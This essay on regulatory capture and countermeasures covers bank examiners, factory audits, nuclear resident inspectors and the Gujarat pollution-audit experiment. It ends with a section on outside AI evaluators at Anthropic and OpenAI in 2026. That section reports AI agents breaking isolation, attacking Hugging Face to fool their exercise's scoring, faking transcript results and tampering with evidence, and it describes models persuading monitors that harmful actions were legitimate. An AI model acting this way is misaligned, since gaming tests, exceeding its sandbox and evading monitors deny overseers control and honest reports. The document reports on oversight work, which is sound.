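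Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, found that federal examiners were almost twice as likely as state examiners to lower a bank's rating. Federal examiners made 62 percent of all downgrades, and 69 percent of those that left a bank with one of the three worst ratings. State examiners raised ratings more often, partly reversing the federal downgrades. The gap was widest in the rating for management quality, where examiners have the most discretion. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital while federal examiners were in charge.

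What happened later suggests that state examiners were too soft, rather than that federal examiners were too harsh. More banks failed in states where the gap between the two was larger, and banks that their state examiners had treated more leniently were more likely to get into severe trouble.

State examiners were more lenient where local unemployment was high, apparently because they cared about the local economy, and where their agencies lacked money and skilled staff. Capture alone does not explain this leniency. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for corruption as a cause, including the hope of a job in banking, though they had named capture by the industry as a partial explanation in the abstract of an earlier version (2012).

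Concern for local jobs is not strictly capture, but it benefits the bank as capture would, and the insurance fund may pay more later.

Correia and colleagues used the same rotation to measure the effects of leniency. Early in the 2007–2009 financial crisis, the schedule happened to give some banks a stricter examiner than others. The difference persisted because overstretched supervisors then concentrated on banks they had already marked as troubled. Banks that got the stricter examiner were 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail during the crisis, compared with an average chance of 3.4 percent, and they closed about a year sooner.

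Many of these banks were probably beyond saving, and the insurance fund's losses on them were lower by about 9 percent of their assets. Some equally weak banks apparently stayed open because their examiners applied a softer standard. But the banks under stricter supervision also lent less, even in types of loan that held up fairly well during the crisis, so an official who hesitates to act in a recession is not always wrong.

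### The revolving door and familiar faces

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected about 35,000 CVs of current and former regulators from a professional networking site. They found that more regulators left for the private sector when and where their agencies took more severe enforcement actions, and that more people joined the agencies too. If examiners went easy on banks in the hope of a job, banks should instead have hired fewer of them when and where enforcement was strict.

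Lucca and colleagues suggest that examiners gain expertise at a regulator that banks later want to hire. On this view, banks facing tough enforcement need people who understand the rules, so an examiner benefits more from expertise than from a reputation for leniency. This could also distort regulation, by giving officials a reason to prefer complicated rules that make their knowledge more valuable.

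The test is crude, as Lucca and colleagues admit. It compares whole agencies and states, so it could easily miss an individual like the MMS inspector who inspected a company's platforms while discussing a job there. It also covers only people who posted their CVs online.

The same CVs show that agencies also lose experience through the revolving door. Of the people who started in bank regulation in 1988, 88 percent stayed at least three years, compared with 64 percent of those who started two decades later. The best educated tended to leave soonest. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports the researchers' warning that restrictions on moving to industry could make it even harder to attract good people.

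The clearest measurement of familiarity comes from factory audits. Clothing, toy and electronics brands hire private auditors to check whether their suppliers follow rules on matters such as child labour, working hours and fire exits. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed 16,795 of these audits, conducted between 2004 and 2009 at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. The auditing company assigned its staff mainly by language and availability, and the researchers compared each factory with itself over time.

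When at least one member of the audit team had audited the factory before, the team recorded 4 percent fewer violations, or about 6.2 instead of 6.5. The analysis controlled for factories' tendency to improve between audits, so improvement probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Familiarity seems to make auditors more lenient, as Kwak's account of cultural capture would predict, but the average effect is small. Teams recorded 8 percent fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid for the audit, about twice the effect of familiarity.

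Training had the opposite effect. For each additional course that a team's best-trained member had taken, the team recorded about 0.14 more violations, so two more courses would roughly offset the effect of a familiar inspector. More experienced teams also found more violations, though each extra year of experience added less. A regulator that rotates its inspectors could therefore easily lose more than it gains if experienced people leave as a result.

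Unannounced audits found only slightly more violations than announced ones, and the difference could have been chance. That is surprising after Upper Big Branch, but some factory violations, such as too few emergency exits, are harder to hide than poor airflow. Perhaps many of these factories also did not bother to hide the violations they could have hidden.

These audits took days rather than years, and the auditors were not government officials, so the 4 percent is a poor guide to what happens to an inspector stationed permanently at a firm. The number of violations also measures success imperfectly. In later work on similar audits, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that factories improved their working conditions more when the monitoring programme was cooperative, especially if the auditors were highly trained. A friendly inspector who knows what to look for may therefore get better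 results than a stern one.

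## Countermeasures against capture, and how well they have worked

Regulators have tried many ways to stop inspectors from growing too close to the firms they inspect. Some limit how long an inspector stays at a site, where they work or which jobs they can take afterwards. Others protect an inspector's findings, for example by sending a second team to check or by requiring a response. Regulators have rarely measured whether these measures work. The main exception is *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which tested a package of reforms on the private auditors who measure factories' pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat.

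### Rotating inspectors

Rotating inspectors every few years gives them less time to make friends at a site. It also gives them a reason to be careful, because the next inspector will look at the site afresh and may find what they overlooked.

The NRC has relaxed its limits on how long resident inspectors can stay at one site. Residents once had to move after five years, but a chapter of its inspection manual later allowed seven (NRC, 2005). The March 2025 edition of that chapter, *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, no longer mentions a maximum and relies on other checks. Residents must spend at least one week a year inspecting another site. Managers must watch each inspector at work once a year if practicable, and assess the inspector's objectivity in every annual review.

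The chapter also tells senior managers to ask the plant's managers for feedback on the NRC's work there, and to correct the problem if a complaint is valid. Companies need some way to report an unfair inspector, but residents who know that their superiors will ask the plant's managers for comments have a reason not to annoy those managers.

The main drawback of rotation is lost knowledge. GAO estimates that a resident needs one to two years to learn a plant, which is 20 to 40 percent of a five-year tour and 14 to 29 percent of a seven-year tour. Overlapping the tours of outgoing and incoming residents helps a little, although the new resident may also pick up the old one's opinion of the plant. At sites other than reactors, the NRC (2026) plans for an overlap of about three months.

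Frequent moves can also make the job harder to fill, and since 2024 the NRC has had a formal programme for tracking recruitment and retention (*Resident Inspector Retention and Recruitment Program Monitoring and Assessment*, 2024). A new posting may also not suit the inspector's expertise. The Union of Concerned Scientists cites a survey in which 19 percent of respondents thought the NRC did not properly consider expertise when it assigned resident inspectors. The NRC assigned one new recruit, who had worked on pressurised-water reactors for 30 years, to boiling-water reactors, the other main type.

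Bank supervisors rotate their senior people more strictly than their junior ones. At the OCC, the examiner in charge of a large bank must move to another bank every five years, according to GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019). The team leaders under that examiner must change positions every ten years but can stay at the same bank, so one person could supervise a bank's lending for ten years and then its asset management for another ten.

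In its *Summary of Responses to Peer Review Recommendations* (2014), the OCC promised to move large-bank examiners to a different bank every five years in cities that had more than one. But in a report the OCC (2016) published, outside reviewers found that the new policy covered only staff outside the union's bargaining unit and mostly offered them different work at the same bank.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, disagreed with a recommendation in GAO (2024) to rotate its case managers, who oversee the supervision of large banks but are not always on site. GAO repeated the recommendation in a June 2026 letter, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*. Examiners had told GAO about potentially inappropriate informal meetings involving case managers and managers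 who overrode examiners' assessments without adequate support.

The evidence for rotation is modest. Familiarity made only a small difference in the study of factory audits. In Gujarat, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, but false reports were still common. Rotation therefore makes most sense for the few people who can overrule a finding, such as the FDIC's case managers, while the people who know the site can stay longer.

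### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period makes it harder for a bank to reward a lenient examiner with a job. Congress passed the main American rule in 2004. It applies to anyone who was a bank's senior examiner for at least two of their last 12 months at a Reserve Bank, according to the Federal Reserve's *SR 21-13 / CA 21-10*. For a year after leaving, they may not accept pay from that bank as an employee, officer, director or consultant. The rule covers only examiners who spend a substantial part of their time on the bank and routinely deal with its staff, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. Regulators must seek penalties against violators, including an industry ban of up to five years, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Broadens Post-Employment Restrictions on Examiners*.

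At first the rule covered mainly the lead examiner at each bank with more than $10 billion in assets. In November 2016 the Federal Reserve (2016) extended it to include deputies, risk officers and team leaders. Funds Society reports that this raised the number of people covered from about 100 to about 250. The Federal Reserve also restricted how its former officers could represent financial firms in dealings with it.

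According to the ABA Banking Journal, the extension does not apply to senior examiners who are responsible for several unaffiliated banks, so an examiner who covers five banks can leave to take a job at any of them. The Federal Reserve's inspector general also found that the four Reserve Banks it sampled had different ways of deciding who counted as a senior examiner, though the examiners it interviewed seemed to understand the rule.

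Nobody seems to have published a measurement of whether the extension made examiners stricter. Lucca and colleagues' results suggest that the hope of a job is not a common reason for leniency. But it can still matter in particular cases. A one-year ban covering ordinary inspectors would have stopped the MMS inspector from joining the company whose platforms he was inspecting.

Longer bans can make it harder for regulators to recruit. GAO warns that too many career restrictions can shrink the pool of available talent. David Beim wanted to bar departing regulators from working at any bank for three years. Under that rule, a compliance specialist like Carmen Segarra, who had spent her career at banks, might never have joined the New York Fed. The one-year rule seems a reasonable compromise, since it removes the most obvious reward and still lets people change careers.

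### Moving examiners out of the bank

In 2013 the OCC asked a team of current and former supervisors from Australia, Canada and Singapore, led by a former International Monetary Fund official, to review how it supervised larger banks. Their report (OCC 2013) recommended moving most resident examiners into shared OCC offices. Some examiners had been at the same bank for years, and the reviewers feared they would become too familiar with its middle managers. They also worried that examiners who saw only one bank might assume its controls were adequate because they had nothing to compare them with, a mistake that even a completely independent examiner could make.

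The OCC accepted the idea but was slow to carry it out. When a review team returned in 2016, most examiners assigned to individual large banks still worked on the banks' premises. The share of staff in OCC offices had risen, but largely because the agency had expanded a group of specialists who already worked there. In 2019 GAO still described large-bank teams as working either in OCC offices or inside the banks.

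The case for moving examiners out of banks rests mostly on the reviewers' judgement. The large banks in their countries had come through the financial crisis well, but that could have many causes besides where examiners sat. Research by Gopalan and colleagues counts against moving out, because it found that banks took more risk after the nearest OCC field office closed. But an examiner across town can still visit easily, and the 2016 reviewers wanted the OCC to keep secure rooms at the banks and have remote access to the banks' information.

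The JPMorgan case suggests that where examiners work matters less than either side supposes. The OCC's on-site examiners missed the gap in the bank's regular reports, and examiners in a government building could have noticed it just as easily.

### Separate missions, better pay and specialists

Some agencies have a motive to go easy on an industry because they are also supposed to help it grow. Splitting the agency can remove that motive, as Congress did in the 1970s when it separated the NRC from the body that promoted nuclear power. The Interior Department tried the same with MMS but has since partly reversed the split. Davis-Besse shows the limits of this remedy. In 2001 the NRC no longer promoted reactors, but one of its official goals was still to reduce unnecessary burdens on their owners.

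The OCC made a much simpler change by deleting a reference in its vision statement to maintaining banks' ability to "compete effectively". The 2013 reviewers had noticed the phrase, and it was gone by 2016. Examiners also told the reviewers that they could not see how the agency's statement of which risks it was willing to accept applied to their daily choices, and a new vision statement will likewise do little if examiners do not use it.

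Higher pay gives inspectors more to lose if they are caught taking favours, but it deters them only if they are likely to be caught. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. Better pay can also help an agency keep experienced people.

An agency can also keep examiners by offering them careers as specialists, who can then challenge the team at a bank. The OCC calls these specialists lead experts. In 2013, those covering large banks had no clear way to appeal when they disagreed with an examiner in charge. By 2016, they helped plan each bank's supervision and could take disagreements to a committee, but they still had no routine say in the bank's rating. Their workload was also growing, and the reviewers advised the OCC to decide which work mattered most.

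### Second teams and comparisons between firms

A second inspection can catch the first team's errors whether that team was friendly to the company, deceived or careless. The NRC tried this in the late 1970s. It now sends a manager to accompany each inspector, which is a weaker check because inspectors are likely to be on their best behaviour that day. Repeating part of the inspection afterwards without warning would reveal more. A second team costs money, but it can check a random sample of inspections, and the possibility of being checked may make every inspector more careful.

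Comparing firms can also expose a problem that seems normal to the people who see it every day. Bank supervisors do this in "horizontal reviews", which examine the same subject at several banks. One of the foreign agencies in the 2013 review spent more than 30 percent of its risk specialists' review time at large banks on such comparisons. Banks liked these reviews because they wanted to know how other banks managed the same risks.

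Comparison between plants helped uncover the hole at Davis-Besse. Workers found it during an inspection that the NRC had asked for because of cracks at Oconee. But comparison helps little when every firm has the same weakness, or when the inspections are poor, as MMS's checks of other rigs were after the Macondo blowout.

Inspectors can also compare a firm with its own past. The NRC's 2025 chapter makes this harder because it requires managers to ensure that resident inspectors do not track or chart minor issues. The rule may keep inspectors focused on serious matters, but it is in tension with the trend reports that the NRC introduced after Davis-Besse, where each clogged filter was a minor issue and only the trend was alarming.

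### Protecting people who disagree

Formal dissent channels let an employee challenge a decision without going outside the agency. Under the NRC's differing professional opinion programme, an employee can object in writing to an agency position, and a panel reviews the objection before a senior manager decides. The OCC has a similar process for examiners who disagree with their superiors, and its ombudsman, who is independent of the supervision staff, can investigate. These appeals are not anonymous, because investigators need the facts, but managers are not allowed to retaliate.

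These channels depend on someone being willing to use them. The three NRC employees who first voted to shut Davis-Besse never filed a formal objection. Minutes of the meeting would have preserved their reasons without requiring them to challenge anyone.

GAO found a similar weakness at the OCC. Examination teams did not have to document the internal discussions or conversations with banks that led to important decisions, and they had to delete drafts of key documents. If a manager softened a finding, the file might contain only the softened version. GAO wanted the agency to keep a fuller record. It made nine recommendations in all, and the OCC agreed with one, disagreed with five and took no position on three.

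FDIC examiners at two of the banks that GAO studied complained that their managers had changed conclusions without consulting them, according to Banking Dive. GAO suggested requiring managers to meet with examiners and discuss such changes. Managers could still overrule an examiner, but they would have to give their reasons first.

Going to an inspector general or a legislature bypasses the agency's managers. Inspectors general produced much of the best evidence about Davis-Besse, Madoff and MMS, but after the damage or too late to affect it. They and GAO can only recommend changes, and an agency can reject their findings, as the NRC's commissioners mostly did over Davis-Besse.

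Whistleblower laws protect people who go outside the chain of command, but often less than they expect. Congress could extend the protection to examiners who, like Segarra, report breaches of guidance. Broader laws would not have helped the miners at Upper Big Branch much, because the miners already had legal protection but could not afford to lose their jobs while waiting for a court to decide.

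### Surprise visits and automatic responses

Unannounced visits are most useful against problems that a firm can hide quickly, such as the poor airflow at Upper Big Branch. They made little difference in the factory audits. A resident inspector can surprise a site without travelling, by turning up at odd hours. The NRC tells residents at non-reactor sites to do some of their inspections on nights and weekends, including between 10 pm and 5 am. These inspections are tiring, but they let the inspector see how the site runs when most managers are away.

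Officials may put off acting even when an inspector finds something serious, but a rule can force them to respond. American bank supervisors rate banks from 1, the best, to 5, and a fall from 2 to 3 can automatically restrict what a bank may do. But OCC staff told the 2013 reviewers that some examiners hesitated to give a 3 because they thought the automatic consequences were too harsh in particular cases. They called a bank on the border between the two ratings a "dirty 2".

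The reviewers suggested dividing the 2 rating into two grades and making the consequences of each rating more flexible. Supervisors in their own countries did not tie their responses to ratings and had colleagues review one another's decisions to keep them consistent. The OCC kept the scale but began tracking banks that were close to a 3 rating and telling them so.

GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) found that the Federal Reserve had no enforceable standards for how banks should govern themselves and manage risk, which may have delayed stronger action against Silicon Valley Bank before it failed in 2023. The Fed's procedures were also unclear about when examiners should recommend enforcement, according to Reg Report's *Delay in taking early action against failed banks* (2024).

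The FDIC has since told its examiners to consider escalating any concern that a bank has repeatedly failed to fix by the end of an examination cycle. GAO calculated that this instruction would have applied as early as 2019 to Signature Bank, which failed in the same month as Silicon Valley Bank. But the examiners would still have been free to decide against escalating.

### The Gujarat experiment

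Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons and measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and smoke. Normally, the plant chooses and pays the auditor. The average price was about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500), less than a proper set of measurements would usually cost. Some auditors evidently reported measurements they had not taken.

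Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on an experiment covering 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly placed 233 plants under a new system for 2009 and 2010, and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
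3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

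Toward the end of the second year, the engineers also made backchecks at plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements. About 29 percent of the auditors' readings at these plants falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. For particles in boiler smoke, the auditors reported 7 percent of readings above the limit, while the engineers found 59 percent above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings lay between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers', which suggests that auditors who invented readings chose ones that were legal but not suspiciously low.

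The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more pollution at plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Plants knew when the auditors were coming, so some might have run their filters only on audit days. That could explain part of the gap between the auditors' readings and the engineers', but probably not most of it, because the gap shrank sharply under the new system even though plants still knew the dates.

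About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants themselves. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. This was substantial because plants' emissions varied widely. For one common measure of water pollution, a standard deviation was nearly seven times the legal limit at plants whose waste water went straight into the environment. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

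The estimate is somewhat fragile because a few very dirty plants under the old system strongly influenced it. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They had good reason to think these readings were genuine, because the same plants had polluted heavily before.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. Honest reports changed behaviour where plants had reason to fear the regulator's response. It threatened to close plants or cut off their utilities in over 70 percent of cases when they were more than ten times over the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases when they were less than one and a half times over.

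The experiment cannot show how much each part of the new system contributed, because every treated plant got all of them. The accuracy bonus is the easiest to separate, since it began a year later. When it started, reported pollution at the treated plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, against a falling trend. That suggests the bonus helped, although something else could have changed at the same time. There is weaker evidence that the backchecks helped. Auditors who had recently been backchecked at a plant under the old system reported more accurately at other plants under that system.

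The results do not separate the effect of random assignment from that of central payment. Higher pay alone probably would not have worked, because taking proper measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant than skipping them, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. An auditor who expected no checks could have made more money by taking the higher fee and continuing to invent the readings.

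Duflo and colleagues estimate the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, though they call the figures "far from definitive". The trial also lasted only two years, and they acknowledge that auditors and backcheckers might eventually collude. The evidence is still much stronger than for any other remedy here, because plants were randomly assigned to the new system and the researchers could check the auditors' answers.

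### Distance and fixed rules

Keeping inspectors at a distance limits how well they know a site, which matters more for some inspections than others. Gujarat's auditors took standard measurements and compared them with a legal limit. They did not need to know a plant well, so assigning them at random did little harm. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for work such as financial auditing, where learning a client's books takes time. A nuclear plant takes even longer to learn. For complex sites, it seems better to leave the inspector in place and have outsiders repeat some of the work.

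Fixed rules stop senior officials from ignoring a finding, but they also give the firm, and sometimes the inspector, a reason to keep the finding just below the threshold. Gujarat's auditors did this dishonestly, while bank examiners who hesitated to give a rating of 3 may have been acting in good faith. At Davis-Besse nobody needed to alter a number, because the leak really was under the limit.

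A rule can force a decision without setting the penalty. For example, if a bank has not corrected a serious finding within a year, the case could go to enforcement automatically unless a named official signs a written reason why it should not. The official could still give a poor reason, but it would be on record under their name. Examiners would have less reason to avoid giving a bad rating if they knew an exception was possible. The agency would still need to repeat a sample of inspections, because the rule covers only problems that inspectors report.

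## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026

The outsiders who worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 came by invitation, on terms the companies had agreed to, whereas the inspectors in the earlier cases had a legal right to enter. Most of the outsiders were from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests the most capable AI models. METR is a third-party evaluator, meaning it is separate from both the companies and the government.

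### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was running AI agents, models that work through long tasks on their own, on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. The agents should have been isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At the end of the month OpenAI let in two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reports their findings, concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the exercises' scoring software worked so that they could fool it.

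The original plan allowed two days on OpenAI's premises. In its first report, the team raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, and OpenAI invited it back for two days in early August. In its second report, the team pointed out gaps, and OpenAI invited it back for two more days with a fuller set of data. The team had taken "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on the last visit that it was usually the name of an agent that was organising much of the work.

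By the end, the team had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and written reasoning. It had also spoken in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. At first OpenAI had supplied only about 285 transcripts, which it found by searching for signs of the break-in. The later set came from a simple search for any agent that had used the board. To test whether this set was complete, the team picked 100 messages at random and checked whether the transcripts included the agent that wrote each one. Because OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts, it could have hidden an agent from this test, but only by removing that agent from both. The OCC's examiners at JPMorgan had no comparable check and took two months to notice that a report was missing.

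The team could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each dataset. It also could not question the main model behind the attack, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not access either. Some of the agents had also tampered with the evidence. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked results, though as far as the team could see, these were all small tests. Agents may also have gained the ability to edit the message board before OpenAI copied it. METR thought it unlikely that they had changed anything important, but could not rule it out.

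Many transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse them. Some of the agents under investigation ran on the same model. METR warned that its AI assistants had much worse judgement than human researchers, and it found cases of tampering that the assistants had missed. Some MMS inspectors similarly depended on the oil companies they inspected, because they needed company staff to explain the equipment.

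OpenAI also chose the dates that the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. This period excluded the agents' use of other message boards since May and their later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about the agents and their behaviour, one of which OpenAI had added. The investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether the company was fixing the right things. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis. But METR did not see the report before publication or check its claims, so METR's involvement is not an endorsement of OpenAI's account.

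METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms. OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR's private report to the company had contained more than 100, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR said that, apart from these excerpts and any other omissions noted in the report, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

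In a footnote to the report, METR wrote that its work depends on good relations with companies, and that it had been "consciously aware" that it might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. This affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although it stood by its conclusions. One of the New York Fed's examiners at Goldman Sachs had a similar worry, but METR had more reason for it because it had come at OpenAI's invitation.

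### Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's terms

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the development of AI, both because of the attack on Hugging Face and because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors. As a first step, he proposed that every company training the most capable models give a team of outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access", which would let them use its offices, tools and documents and talk to its staff much as an employee would. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step without waiting for its competitors, and called on governments to require it of them.

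Amodei cited banking as a precedent, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's employees. Research on banks supports close supervision, since banks took more risk when their supervisors left or moved away. But bank examiners have a legal right to a bank's records and the bank cannot remove them, while Anthropic's evaluators have only the rights the company has agreed to.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the first team came from METR. The Japanese journalist Kanehiro Akinai describes the terms in detail in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Six METR employees received company hardware, workspace, and access to internal tools and systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk-assessment team. Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague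 working on alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend.

Anthropic withholds some information from the team, including customer data, legally privileged communications, and the internal design of its models. It explained that evaluators, like bank examiners, also work with other companies and could leak something by accident. It thinks a model's design is seldom relevant to assessing risk, and will consider sharing it when it is. The six are also separated from the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. The concern about leaks is reasonable, since METR's *Updates* disclose that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

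Anthropic divides its evaluators into three tiers. It decides what evaluators in the lowest tier see and must approve what they publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can remove information in certain categories. METR has the fullest access and the same publication rights as the middle tier. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company decides whether something falls into a category it can redact. METR can state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified and how much access it really had.

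Anthropic's standard for independence is that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. It thinks their funding should eventually come from governments or from a fund with several contributors. According to Akinai, neither source exists yet, so Anthropic is discussing trials in which METR and other non-profit evaluators would use their own funds.

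The published terms are least clear about whether Anthropic can end the arrangement. Akinai describes an enforceable contract with the METR team but mentions no minimum period and no limit on Anthropic's power to withdraw access. Anthropic stresses that it is letting evaluators in voluntarily. It also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators, but the pledge would not by itself give METR a right to stay.

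### The other evaluators, and OpenAI's promise

Only METR's team has this level of access. SecureBio, a research organisation that works on biological threats, has reviewed what Anthropic says about chemical and biological weapons. For its first review, published in July, SecureBio received an unredacted risk report and 110 pages of additional material. Anthropic also answered more than 70 questions over two months. SecureBio agreed with Anthropic that the risk of its Claude Opus 4.6 model helping someone make a known weapon was very small but not negligible. It also agreed that the risk for new kinds of weapon was low but quite uncertain. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review. Anthropic will consider wider access once SecureBio finishes a second review.

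In September, Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture announced that Accenture and its AI business, Faculty, would test Anthropic's models, look for ways around their safeguards and assess their alignment. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own standard for independence. In the factory audits that Short and colleagues studied, auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid. Accenture is much larger than the firms that measured smoke in Gujarat and presumably depends less on any one client, but it also has a joint business with Anthropic to protect.

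Anthropic is also in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, has argued that evaluators need the right expertise and repeatable methods as well as access. She also pointed out that testing only a model may miss the effect of the software around it, which can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Amodei's essay by saying that his company would do the same. METR's published work on OpenAI so far consists of fixed-term projects. Besides the six days on the Hugging Face attack, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to watch its own agents for misbehaviour, and found a number of new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting the working system, but METR has not verified this,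 according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A METR employee had done a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in the spring, so short visits were possible well before anyone promised permanent teams.

### METR's October review

On 20 October, five days after Anthropic's announcement, METR reviewed part of a risk report the company had published in August. Anthropic had concluded that, as of 15 July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. METR agreed, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and was not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

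Anthropic had judged whether a model could get past its monitoring using the results of a test of whether models could hide what they were doing. One of METR's criticisms was that the test left out some methods that models had since used in real incidents, such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate.

METR had also read the private version of the risk report, which included examples of worrying behaviour by models and of how the monitoring had responded. These examples led METR to think the monitoring was weaker, and the risk of models sabotaging safety research higher, than the public version suggested. METR recommended that Anthropic publish four of the items it had removed, and wanted the company to attack its own monitoring system end to end to find gaps.

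METR did not use the new access for the review, which it had begun under older terms that let Anthropic block publication or redact any part. Anthropic did neither, and METR says the company's comments led only to small wording changes and a better method for one experiment. This is good evidence that Anthropic was willing to let a critical review appear, but outsiders cannot tell whether METR would have written a harsher one if Anthropic had had no veto.

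METR had reviewed Anthropic's reports before. In May, METR (2026) published a review of what the company's February report said about the risks of automating AI research, along with an updated version that anticipated changes to the report.

### How fast is Anthropic's research speeding up?

METR's longest piece of work at Anthropic examined how much AI was accelerating the company's research. It ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more than it had expected. It saw results for unreleased models and learned when most employees had begun using them. METR did not ask to try these models itself.

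METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions. METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Part of the evidence was an index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95 percent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Analysing the data under other assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's subjective estimate was that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up.

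In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure, saying on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave the estimate little weight. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a model to train, and the experiment may not work.

METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. Its private estimate was just below two, with a note that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference is small, and Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but METR could not have noticed the difference without the private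 report. Similarly, MSHA had to compare two sets of books to see what the operator of the Upper Big Branch mine had left out of the official set.

On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

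### The redacted evidence

Readers of the November assessment cannot check much of this. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. In a table, it listed the topics it could not discuss, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

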